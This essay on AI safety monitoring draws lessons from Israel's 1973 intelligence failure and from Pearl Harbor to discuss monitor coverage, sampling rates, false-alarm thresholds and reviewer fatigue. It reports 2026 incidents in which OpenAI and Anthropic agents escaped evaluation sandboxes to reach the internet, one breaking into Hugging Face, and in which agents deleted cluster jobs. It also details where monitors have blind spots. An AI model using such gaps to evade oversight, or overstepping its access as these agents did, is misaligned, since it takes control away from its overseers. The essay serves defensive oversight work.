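In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor of international relations at Haifa University, argues that confusion about whether the devices were on is the missing explanation for why Israel failed to mobilize in time despite having so much information. Egypt began another large exercise on October 1, and Zeira's subordinates wanted to listen in. Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, testified that he had asked to turn the devices on two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war,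 documents show*. Zeira kept refusing, partly because he feared losing the devices and partly because he was sure that no war was coming.

Zeira's superiors thought the devices were on. The chief of staff, David Elazar, later said he had twice asked whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. On the Friday morning before the attack, the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Dayan later told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, that he had believed Egypt could not plan a war unnoticed, largely because he assumed the devices were active. Elazar had reasoned that if they showed no sign of war, everything must be all right. The silence therefore did more damage than a lack of information would have, because it made the troop movements and other warnings look less serious. Bar-Joseph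 notes that the leaders asked what the devices were picking up but never whether they were working.

Zeira told the commission that he would switch the devices on in a "situation of uncertainty," and that for most of that week he had no doubt he was watching an exercise. A device that runs only when its owner has doubts can't correct an owner who is confident and wrong. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it monitored a project only after somebody had complained about it.

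### What remains in dispute

People who were involved still disagree about when the devices were on. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated them, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on Thursday night, to end by six on Friday morning. That would mean the devices had been off for about three hours when Zeira told Dayan that the lines were quiet. Zeira said he had a document from the operator showing that they ran until eleven that morning, more than nine hours in all, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that this was real listening, and cites a telegram from Friday afternoon that listed the lines covered and the few unimportant things heard on them. If Zeira and Kipnis are right, "totally quiet" was a fair description of one night, but Dayan could learn nothing from it about the days before.

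It is also unclear whether listening all week would have helped. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew that Israel was listening and sent written orders in envelopes to switch from exercise to attack. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks the devices would have added nothing to what Israel already had. Uri Naaman, also an intelligence officer then, remembers them as more useful. He says they produced "no gold" but let analysts get a sense of what was going on behind the Egyptian deception.

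Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees with Bar-Joseph that the devices were off and that Zeira misled his superiors, but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off. In Raz's view, Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first, for political reasons, and did not need to know the exact hour. Raz's account contradicts Dayan's own testimony. Zeira denied that his answer to Dayan had referred to the devices at all.

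Gilboa, who once headed research in Israeli military intelligence, goes further in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded* and says the episode has no particular lesson for intelligence. Gilboa considers another warning, from the Friday afternoon, more instructive. That may be right for analysts, but the part of the story that is useful to anyone responsible for a monitor doesn't depend on most of the disputed points. Even Zeira confirmed turning down Digli's requests, and several people who relied on the devices testified that they had believed the devices were on.

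### How much a silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows what the misunderstanding cost. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance of war this week, and then hears nothing from the devices. Suppose also that they never raise a false alarm. (All these numbers are invented.)

| State of the devices | Chance of war after a silent week |
| --- | --- |
| On, and 90% likely to pick up preparations for war | 2.4% |
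| On, but only 10% likely to pick them up | 18% |
| Off | 20% |

The first figure comes from dividing the chance of a war that the devices miss (0.2 × 0.1) by the total chance of silence (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8). Dayan and Elazar reasoned as if the first row applied, but for most of the week they were in the last. If Shapira is right about the devices, Dayan and Elazar would have been in the middle row at best, and silence would have been very weak evidence against war even with the devices on.

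What an AI monitor's silence means also depends on whether the monitor read the activity and how well it recognizes misbehavior. The second, its recall, is hard to measure. Knowing whether the monitor was on mostly requires keeping records, so there is much less excuse for getting that wrong.

### Gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2026) explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that its agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. For these tests, OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards and was not running its monitor for the agents' written reasoning. The activity that led to the break-in had started in May, and the main attack began on July 8 and peaked from July 11 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

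OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident and knew by then what to look for. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the European think tank cep, also questions whether such a monitor could be precise enough, because a signal that appears in millions of runs gives staff little to act on. The first usable signs came from infrastructure telemetry, which is a good reason to keep more than one kind of record, since each can reveal gaps in the others.

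Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. One of its monitoring gaps was that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in those eleven months.

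Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it was able to have Claude Sonnet 5 check every message from a person. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Counting flags each week might have exposed the fault much earlier. Over eleven months, 1,197 transcripts is about 25 a week. If the original classifiers had been flagging at close to that rate, the chance of a given week having no flags would have been less than one in ten billion, assuming flags arrive independently. Red-teaming comes in bursts, so the true odds are less extreme, but eleven months of zeros would still have been very strange. Perhaps nobody had estimated how many flags to expect. Anthropic's February 2026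 risk report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that it has other unknown gaps of this kind.

The agents that deleted jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters were also unmonitored. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee who launched the main agent, and no monitor covered the sub-agents either. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had quietly copied some files instead, the company might never have found out. This gap was smaller than the one on the contractor platforms but worse in one respect, because a developer can run a monitor late only if it has kept the transcript.

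Anthropic also missed some of its own evidence when it searched for break-ins. Its first search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic (2026) says that it was in a hurry to disclose them and had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

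A more general problem is that the search began with a list based on what people believed about which environments could reach the internet. The incidents happened because those beliefs were wrong, so the list was likely to be wrong too. Anthropic's later scan of 481 million transcripts avoided this problem by looking for traces of a connection in the transcripts themselves.

A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) notes that the April incident, the earliest known at first, went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven. The letter also notes that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

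In several of these cases, a developer had relaxed its safeguards for a sensible reason and lost its monitoring as well. Blocking can spoil a test of what a model can do, so evaluators have to turn it off, but reading the transcript afterwards doesn't interfere with the test. Anthropic grouped the two together in its July 30 report, writing that the models had run without "the classifiers and monitoring we usually implement to prevent misuse." A developer that controls them separately can turn off blocking and keep monitoring.

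### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives sampling rates for its offline monitors, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the passage. Here, a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All of it |
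| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, in addition to the above | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that sees prompts also reads whatever the output-only monitor flags, and about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach it at some point. These rates apply to most internal users. Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, though it logs most of that use. It also admits that an AI could in principle predict some of the gaps. Mowshowitz objects to exempting steps without a tool call and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review. That seems right, because it would add little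 work and a developer that never reviews these steps can't learn whether it was wrong to exempt them.

The digest of the Risk Report states that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's own posts don't support this. Its four incidents occurred on infrastructure dedicated to evaluations, and its August 31 post says that its monitoring work had "missed" evaluations, above all third-party ones. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and the post does not give the size of that sample. The other incident, which the digest names as the main reason for the new rating, occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when the Risk Report came out. It would be odd to count them as internal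 traffic. The 0.2% figure may be right for Anthropic's own incidents, but that is a guess.

Anthropic has since closed some of these gaps. It extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use and built a classifier that checks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar one now runs in the riskier training environments. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it has asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously. Offline monitoring still doesn't cover some internal agent use, and Anthropic did not publish sampling rates for the newly covered activity.

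More coverage alone would not have been enough. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one it considers most worrying, even though they were given the transcript.

### What a 0.2% sample can miss

A monitor that makes no mistakes but reads only 0.2% of transcripts, chosen independently at random, has a 0.2% chance of catching a single incident. If there are *n* incidents, it misses each with probability 0.998, so its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, or about 18% for 100 incidents. The same formula, with 0.998 replaced by one minus the sampling rate, gives the results for Anthropic's other sampling rates.

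| Share sampled | 1 incident | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven separate runs. If the 0.2% guess is right and Anthropic samples whole transcripts, even a perfect monitor would have had about a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven.

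A team that finds no incidents in a 0.2% sample can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 1,500 in total, because the chance of sampling none of 1,500 incidents is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. The limit is the same whether the sample came from one million transcripts or a hundred million. It falls to about 60 incidents at a 5% sampling rate and about 10 at 25%. All of these limits are higher if the monitor misses some of the incidents it reads.

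A small sample is enough to detect common misbehavior. If 1% of a million transcripts contained a particular kind of misbehavior, a 0.2% sample would include about 20 examples. Mowshowitz paraphrases the Risk Report's argument as being that Anthropic would notice from its monitoring if its models were misbehaving badly. He replies that Anthropic did not notice its models reaching the internet until it went back to look. Both have a point, because sampling provides decent evidence against misbehavior that is widespread in the sampled traffic but almost no evidence against a handful of serious incidents. It therefore makes sense to read everything from agents that could do great damage and to sample the rest.

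One of two important assumptions in the calculation is that the system samples whole transcripts. The incidents at Anthropic lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a run that long can include many separate calls to the model. If the system sampled calls instead, it would have an 86% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 1,000. Whether that helps depends on which call it reads, because a late call may carry most of the run's history in its prompt, while an early call's output may look harmless.

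The 18% figure also assumes that each incident has an independent chance of being sampled. If all 100 incidents come from one project whose logs never reach the monitor, the chance of catching any of them is zero. Real gaps tend to affect a whole platform, employee or set of evaluations, so the company's average sampling rate can look adequate while some part of the company has no coverage.

### Keeping a record of coverage

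A team can't find such gaps from the monitoring system, because it records only the activity it receives. The team can build a better coverage list from billing records, access keys and the logs of the machines that run the models, since an agent can hardly do anything without using computing power. If the machines served ten billion tokens last week and the transcript store holds nine billion from that week, the team has to account for the other billion. Recent gaps involved evaluations, outside testers' environments, contractor platforms, sub-agents and employees with exemptions, so these need the closest checks.

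For each source of activity, the list should show the records, the monitors, the sampling rate and who can turn each monitor off. Some sources will have no monitor, a few perhaps for good reason, but each exemption should have a named owner and an expiry date. The outdated instructions behind the deleted jobs would have been easier to catch if someone had been required to renew them. If a team doesn't yet have the resources to monitor a source, it should at least keep the transcripts so that it can search them later.

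A list shows what the monitors are supposed to read. To check that they are reading it, a team can send harmless test transcripts containing something so blatant that any working monitor would flag it. If no flag arrives within a set time, the system alerts someone. The test must be easy, because a miss on a hard case could mean that the monitor was running but misclassified the transcript.

The test also has to start where the agents work. On the contractor platforms, a test typed in from a contractor's account would have exposed the fault on the first day, but one fed straight into the classifiers would have passed because the classifiers were working. The test needs to check logging as well as blocking, because the faulty setting disabled both.

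Tests need to be frequent. Israel's devices had regular maintenance tests but were off between them, so a successful test showed that they could work but not that they were normally running. An outage can go unnoticed for about an hour with an hourly signal and for about three months with a quarterly one.

A monitor that samples 0.2% of transcripts will skip about 499 of every 500 test signals. The team can mark test transcripts so that the sampler always picks them, but then the test no longer checks the sampler. To check that too, the team can count the transcripts the monitor has read. If a source produced a million transcripts, the monitor should have read about 2,000 of them, and random variation will rarely move that by more than 100 or so. If it read only 1,800, something is probably keeping some transcripts from reaching the monitor.

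What managers see should keep "not monitored" separate from "nothing found." A weekly report (again with invented entries) could look like this.

| Source | Share read | Last successful test | Flags | Entry in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents | 100% | Today | 14 | 14 flags, in review |
| Evaluations | 0.2% | Today | 0 | Nothing found in the sample; could have missed up to about 1,500 cases |
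| Contractor platform | Unknown | 9 days ago | 0 | Not monitored for up to nine days; transcripts kept |
| Exempt employees | None | Never | 0 | Not monitored; no transcripts |

A report that gave only the number of flags would show zero in all three cases. The entry for exempt employees is the most worrying because nobody will ever be able to check what happened there.

The person who can switch a monitor off should not be the only one who knows it is off. When the commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted Elazar about the devices, he answered that he did not usually pass the buck upward. He may well have been entitled to leave them off without consulting anyone, but Elazar was planning the country's defense assuming they were on. An automatic notice to everyone who receives the monitor's reports would prevent this without taking away anyone's authority.

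Outsiders can help because they have not absorbed the company's assumptions about what its monitors cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators with employee-like access check whether monitoring covers the agent activity that matters most. Anthropic's fourth incident suggests that preparing material for outsiders is also useful, since staff found the missing transcripts while assembling a complete set for METR.

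## Setting thresholds when misbehavior is rare

Most monitors can score each transcript by how suspicious it looks, and the developer has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless transcripts, which makes the real cases harder to find. Serious misbehavior by AI agents appears to be so rare that even a very accurate monitor's flags will almost all be false alarms.

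### From base rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives a monitor's precision from its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all transcripts that contain misbehavior and that the monitor flags. The denominator is the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags, including harmless ones.

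Suppose a developer's agents produce 100 million transcripts a week, and 20 of them contain serious misbehavior. The 20 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the serious cases and produces 100,000 flags a week, about as many as Anthropic's. It then flags 18 of the 20 cases, along with 99,982 harmless transcripts. Its false positive rate is only 0.1%, but its precision, the share of flags that are real cases, is just 0.018%. Someone who reviewed 50 of these flags at random each week would find a real case about once every two years.

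The developer therefore needs a second filter to choose the 50 flags that people will read. If 9 of the 18 real cases are among those 50, the filter can pass only 41 harmless flags. It must pass half of the real cases but only about 0.04% of the harmless flags, or one in 2,400.

Odds make it easier to see how much each stage has to contribute. Before monitoring, the odds that a given transcript is a serious case are 1 to 5 million. The first monitor is 900 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one (90% against 0.1%), which raises the odds to about 1 to 5,600. The second filter has to raise them by another factor of about 1,200 to reach 9 to 41.

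The second of these improvements is probably harder to achieve. The harmless transcripts that reach the filter all looked suspicious enough for the first monitor to flag, such as genuine security research or an agent deleting files because someone asked it to. A model given the same question and the same text will tend to repeat the first monitor's mistakes. The filter is more likely to succeed if it has new information, such as network logs or the original request. Even if the filter meets the target, 11 of the week's 20 serious cases never reach a person.

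Precision also depends heavily on the assumed base rate. With 2,000 cases a week instead of 20, the same monitor would flag 1,800 of them, and almost 2% of its flags would be correct. At the same threshold, a monitor can therefore be useful for common, mild misbehavior and nearly useless for rare, serious misbehavior.

### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines the same problem in software that watches a computer system for intruders. Its example is a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer. The site generates a million log records a day and suffers at most two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, it has to find at most two bad groups among 100,000.

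| Intrusions caught | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions barely changes how far the officer can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognize intrusions does. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of expected intrusions rather than the number of harmless events. The monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate looks much worse by that standard, because it produces about 5,600 false flags for each real one.

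He also worked out that an event without an alarm is almost always harmless, however bad the detector is, because almost every event is harmless. A monitor that never flagged anything would be almost always right but useless for warning, like the Foreign Office official who denied every year that war was coming.

Axelsson compared his requirements with published test results and found that several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting the requirements, but in the largest test, detection rates fell sharply for previously unseen attacks.

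His argument needs some adjustment for AI monitoring. He assumed that a person would look at every alarm, but a developer can have a second model read 100,000 flags fairly cheaply. The limit then applies to the last automated stage, because people see only what that stage passes on. He also admitted that his base rate was a guess and that he had treated all intrusions as one kind of event. A low false positive rate is also not enough, because a monitor that flagged only one blatant case a year would have perfect precision but prevent very little harm.

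### Moving the threshold and improving the monitor

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, distinguishes between a monitor's ability to tell real cases from harmless ones and the threshold someone has set for it. If the scores of harmless transcripts and real cases are plotted on separate graphs, the harmless transcripts form a hump at the low end and the real cases form a hump further up. The threshold is a vertical line across both graphs. Someone can move the line without changing the monitor, but moving the humps further apart requires a better monitor.

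Suppose both humps are bell curves of the same width. A monitor with 90% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate then has humps about 4.4 standard deviations apart. The table compares it with a better monitor, whose humps are 5.4 standard deviations apart, again for 100 million transcripts a week.

| False flags a week | False positive rate | Recall of the original monitor | Recall of the better monitor |
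| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 74% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 54% | 87% |
| 50 | 0.00005% | 30% | 68% |

Instead of adding a second filter, a team could raise the original monitor's threshold until only about 50 false flags remained, but the monitor would then catch 6 of the 20 serious cases. The better monitor would catch about 14 with the same number of false flags, which the original can't do at any threshold. If a team can't find an acceptable threshold, it should improve the monitor instead, perhaps by giving it clearer instructions or access to other records.

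Real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves so far from the average. Some harmless transcripts, especially from security work, look almost exactly like misbehavior, and they will keep producing false flags at thresholds where a bell curve would give almost none. The table shows the rough shape of the trade-off, but a team would have to measure its own monitor to get usable numbers.

Engineers usually draw the trade-off as a ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Both rates are zero when the monitor flags nothing and 100% when it flags everything. As Axelsson points out, a detector that flags everything with a certain feature may catch every real case, but it will also flag harmless cases that share the feature.

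A team comparing two monitors should measure their recall at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, one may have higher recall only because its threshold is lower. The rate should also be low enough that the team can review the resulting flags, because a monitor that does better at a 5% false positive rate may do worse at 0.1%. In the example above, a 5% rate would produce five million flags a week.

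### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its own models shows how extreme these ratios can be. Anthropic deliberately made the scan broad, including all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and sub-agent logs.

The first stage, which looked for public IP addresses, web addresses and the like, passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

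The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first stage passed on about 1.3 million transcripts for each one that came from an incident. That is too many for people to read, but the setting was sensible for a first stage because later stages cannot recover a case that the first one drops. The second stage had to be far more selective. To leave people with about 100 transcripts, for example, it could have passed only one in every 100,000 harmless transcripts.

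The choice of transcripts also changed the base rate. For its July report, Anthropic looked only at 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found six that belonged to incidents, or one in 23,500. In the wide scan, the rate was one in 69 million. Concentrating on the riskiest activity made real cases almost 3,000 times as common among the transcripts examined, a greater improvement than either stage achieves in the example of the 20 serious cases, but the July selection left out the fourth incident.

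The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of high recall. Even if the four were independent tests, a scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so a recall of around 50% would be hard to rule out. The four were not independent, because all of them happened in evaluations from one outside partner after a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. A scan that caught one was therefore likely to catch the rest. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it ran the scan, so cases that the designers had never seen would have been a fairer test.

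The fact that the scan found no other incidents is more informative. If it catches at least half of incidents like these, and there had been five more, the chance of missing all five would have been at most about 3%. That is decent evidence that the 481 million transcripts don't contain many more break-ins of this kind.

It is not evidence about other kinds of misbehavior. If an agent had tampered with a test result inside Anthropic's own systems without mentioning any web address, the first stage would have discarded the transcript. Claude could also have accepted an agent's mistaken explanation of its own behavior, as one of Anthropic's offline monitors did when the company tested the monitor on the most worrying of the four incidents.

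### Recall varies from case to case

A figure such as 90% recall is an average over the test cases, and recall can be much lower on the cases that matter. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that leading models miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones, so tests that use only short transcripts probably overstate recall.

Suppose a monitor has 90% recall on short transcripts and 60% on long ones, and 16 of the week's 20 serious cases occur in long runs. Its overall recall will be 66%, or about 13 of the 20 cases. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted at least ten hours, so recall on long transcripts may matter most. *Classifier Context Rot* also reports that checking a run at several points can help, because the monitor may then see a dangerous action while it is still recent.

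Recall also depends on the setting. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through the classifier that blocks risky actions in its coding product. The classifier would have denied 66% of the agent's actions in one incident, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. According to Anthropic, the third figure was so low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

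A different set of classifiers, built to stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks, flagged more than 40% of the turns in all three incidents. Anthropic doesn't run them during cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much there. When the model is assigned to attack something, almost everything it does resembles an attack, so a threshold that works well in ordinary use becomes unusable.

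The unit of measurement also affects how good a monitor looks. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in 63% of harmless runs that are 1,000 actions long. Likewise, a monitor that recognizes only 7% of the bad actions in a run may still flag that run. Axelsson listed the choice of unit among the problems he had not solved. A team should at least state whether its rates refer to actions or whole runs, and report them separately for short and long runs.

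### Choosing a threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose the burden of reviewing a flag is C and reviewing a real case prevents harm H, measured in the same units. If a flag has probability p of being real, reviewing it prevents pH of harm on average, so review is worthwhile when p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of an expert's time at $120 an hour, so it costs $20. These figures and the amounts of harm in this table are invented.

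| What the flag suggests | Harm that review would prevent | Review if the chance of a real case is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent in a sandbox skipped a permission check | $2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| An agent that can delete shared files skipped a permission check | $200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| An agent broke into an outside company's system | $20 million | 1 in 1 million |
| An agent tampered with the safety tests of the next model | $2 billion | 1 in 100 million |

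The behavior in the first two rows is the same, but the thresholds differ a hundredfold because the agents have different access. A pipeline therefore needs data on what an agent could have done with its permissions as well as what it did. Many developers could add the permissions data automatically from their access records.

Flags should also be reviewed in order of expected harm. A flag with a 30% chance of being a skipped check in a sandbox represents $600 of expected harm. A flag with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tampering with safety tests represents $200,000. If the pipeline sorts flags by how suspicious they look, the sandbox flag comes first and a person may never review the tampering flag.

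This method stops working in the last row of the table. The threshold there, 1 in 100 million, is lower than the assumed base rate of serious misbehavior, 1 in 5 million, so people would have to read every transcript from an agent that could reach the safety tests, flagged or not. A team would probably do better to take that access away from most of its agents than to dispute the $2 billion, which is only a guess, because removing access reduces the possible harm whatever the true figure is. The team would also be wise to reserve some reviews for each type of misbehavior, so that a very large guess for one type doesn't use up all 50.

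The same calculation shows what it would cost to remove the limit of 50 reviews. In the earlier example, 9 of the 18 real cases that the monitor flagged remain among the 99,950 flags that nobody reads. Reading all of those flags would cost about $2 million a week, or $222,000 for each real case. A developer that keeps the limit is in effect deciding that catching a serious case is worth less than $222,000, unless it can't find enough reviewers or expects that so many false alarms would make them careless. That may be reasonable, but the developer should make the decision knowingly.

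All of this requires actual probabilities, and a monitor's scores usually aren't probabilities. A score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the flag has an 83% chance of being real, and when real cases are rare the chance may be one in thousands. A team can estimate the chance by recording how many past flags at each score turned out to be real. This works for mild misbehavior, but serious cases are too rare. If reviewers checked five of the 99,950 unread flags at random each week, they would find one of the nine real cases about once every 43 years.

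### Warning now or waiting for more evidence

A fixed threshold doesn't account for the effects of waiting. A team that receives an ambiguous flag can often learn more by waiting, but the agent may do more damage in the meantime. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, works through this choice for a naval analyst in the ten days before Pearl Harbor.

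The analyst in the model starts on November 27, 1941, believing that the Japanese carriers are in home waters, where American radio analysts had placed them the day before. The model divides the Pacific into triangles with sides that a fleet could sail in a day. Every 12 hours, after hearing nothing from the carriers, the analyst updates the probabilities of where they are and where they are going, because radio silence was more likely in some places than in others. The analyst then compares the expected loss from issuing an alert now with the expected loss from issuing it later.

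Blum and Paté-Cornell tried to start from the beliefs officials held at the time. They gave Manila Bay an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' target and Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, a 9.5% chance. In their model, the alert had to come at least two days before an attack to be fully useful. They set the harm from the alert at one hundred-thousandth of the harm from a successful surprise attack on Oahu. They also gave waiting some value, since American forces were still building up.

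Under these assumptions, the best date to warn Oahu was December 2, five days before the attack. The chance of an attack there was then too small to be visible on the paper's graph. On December 6 it was still only 2.5% for the following week, and Manila Bay remained the more likely target throughout. An alert was worthwhile because its burden was so small compared with the possible loss, which is the same reasoning as comparing p with C ÷ H. An alert on November 27 would have been premature, since the carriers needed at least four and a half days to come within range of Oahu.

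Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge the model's weaknesses. They found no record of how officials weighed the consequences, so they relied on their own sense of history, and they already knew the outcome. The date depends strongly on the assumed loss and the carriers' likely speed. The model required about 14,000 probability estimates, most of them generated by simple rules. It also can't correct a wrong starting belief or warn of an attack that nobody has thought to include.

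On December 5, the model's chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about half a percent, and the chance within two days can't have been higher. By the C ÷ H rule, a timely alert would have been worthwhile only if it cost no more than half a percent of the loss. A single alert lasting a few days would surely have cost less than that. But the Navy would have had to repeat the alert every time the danger looked similar, and the model doesn't count those repeats. It assumes war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. In AI monitoring most alerts are false, so a team that borrows the model has to include the cost of repeated alarms.

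To decide whether to pause a flagged agent, a team can compare the expected cost of pausing now with the expected cost of waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the misbehavior is real, a closer reading will settle the question in an hour, and pausing a harmless agent for that hour costs $500. Pausing now has an expected cost of $475 (95% of $500). If a misbehaving agent could do $4,000 of damage in the hour, waiting has an expected cost of $200, so it is better to wait. If it could do $100,000 of damage, waiting has an expected cost of $5,000, and the team should pause the agent at once, even though the evidence is the same.

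Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in time. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that it almost always reviews transcripts within a week of their creation. Even so, a review could easily have come too late for the runs in Anthropic's four incidents, the longest of which lasted about 34 hours.

A monitoring team also risks waiting for a certainty that never comes. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that leaders who count on an unambiguous warning have a false sense of security. A team can guard against this by giving each type of flag a review deadline, based on how long the agent would need to do serious damage and how long it takes to stop it. If nobody has cleared the agent by then, the system pauses it automatically.

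## Keeping reviewers attentive after many false alarms

At almost any workable threshold, most of the flags reviewers read will be false alarms. After a long run of them, reviewers may respond more slowly or stop responding. They may also read every flag and still miss the real case because they have stopped expecting one. The share of real cases that reviewers catch therefore depends partly on which flags the earlier stages send them.

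### Israel's alert of May 1973

In April 1973 a highly placed Egyptian source warned Israel that war was imminent. In the usual account, Elazar, the chief of staff, put the army on alert and Israel called up some reservists, although Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. No attack came. Reservists made up 80% of the army, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, so any large call-up took many people away from their jobs.

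The episode is often blamed for Israel being caught unprepared in October. Zeira had been right, which raised his standing, and another call-up looked like another waste of money. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had also called 1971 "the Year of Decision" and made more threats in 1972 without attacking. By 1973 Israeli intelligence regarded him as "a case of crying wolf," as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* puts it. Many Egyptian artillery units and much of the equipment for crossing the Suez Canal stayed near the front after May, so their presence in October was nothing new.

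But the May alarm may have been correct. The Times of Israel profile of Zeira reports that Egypt had only postponed its attack. If so, Israel was wrong to treat the alert as a false alarm.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects both versions. It uses the minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that Egypt was not about to attack in May and that Israel's leaders did not think it was. They called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The discussions that spring did produce a directive to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the army ignored it when that time came.

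Minutes written at the time are better evidence about the call-up than later memoirs, but they can't show what officials believed about the May alert by October, which is what a cry-wolf effect would depend on. Elazar, at least, had not stopped responding to warnings. Shmuel Even points out in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019) that on October 5 Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, despite Zeira's very low estimate of the chance of war. This was far from enough, since most of the army was still at home. The May alert probably made a full call-up harder to justify, but it is hard to say by how much.

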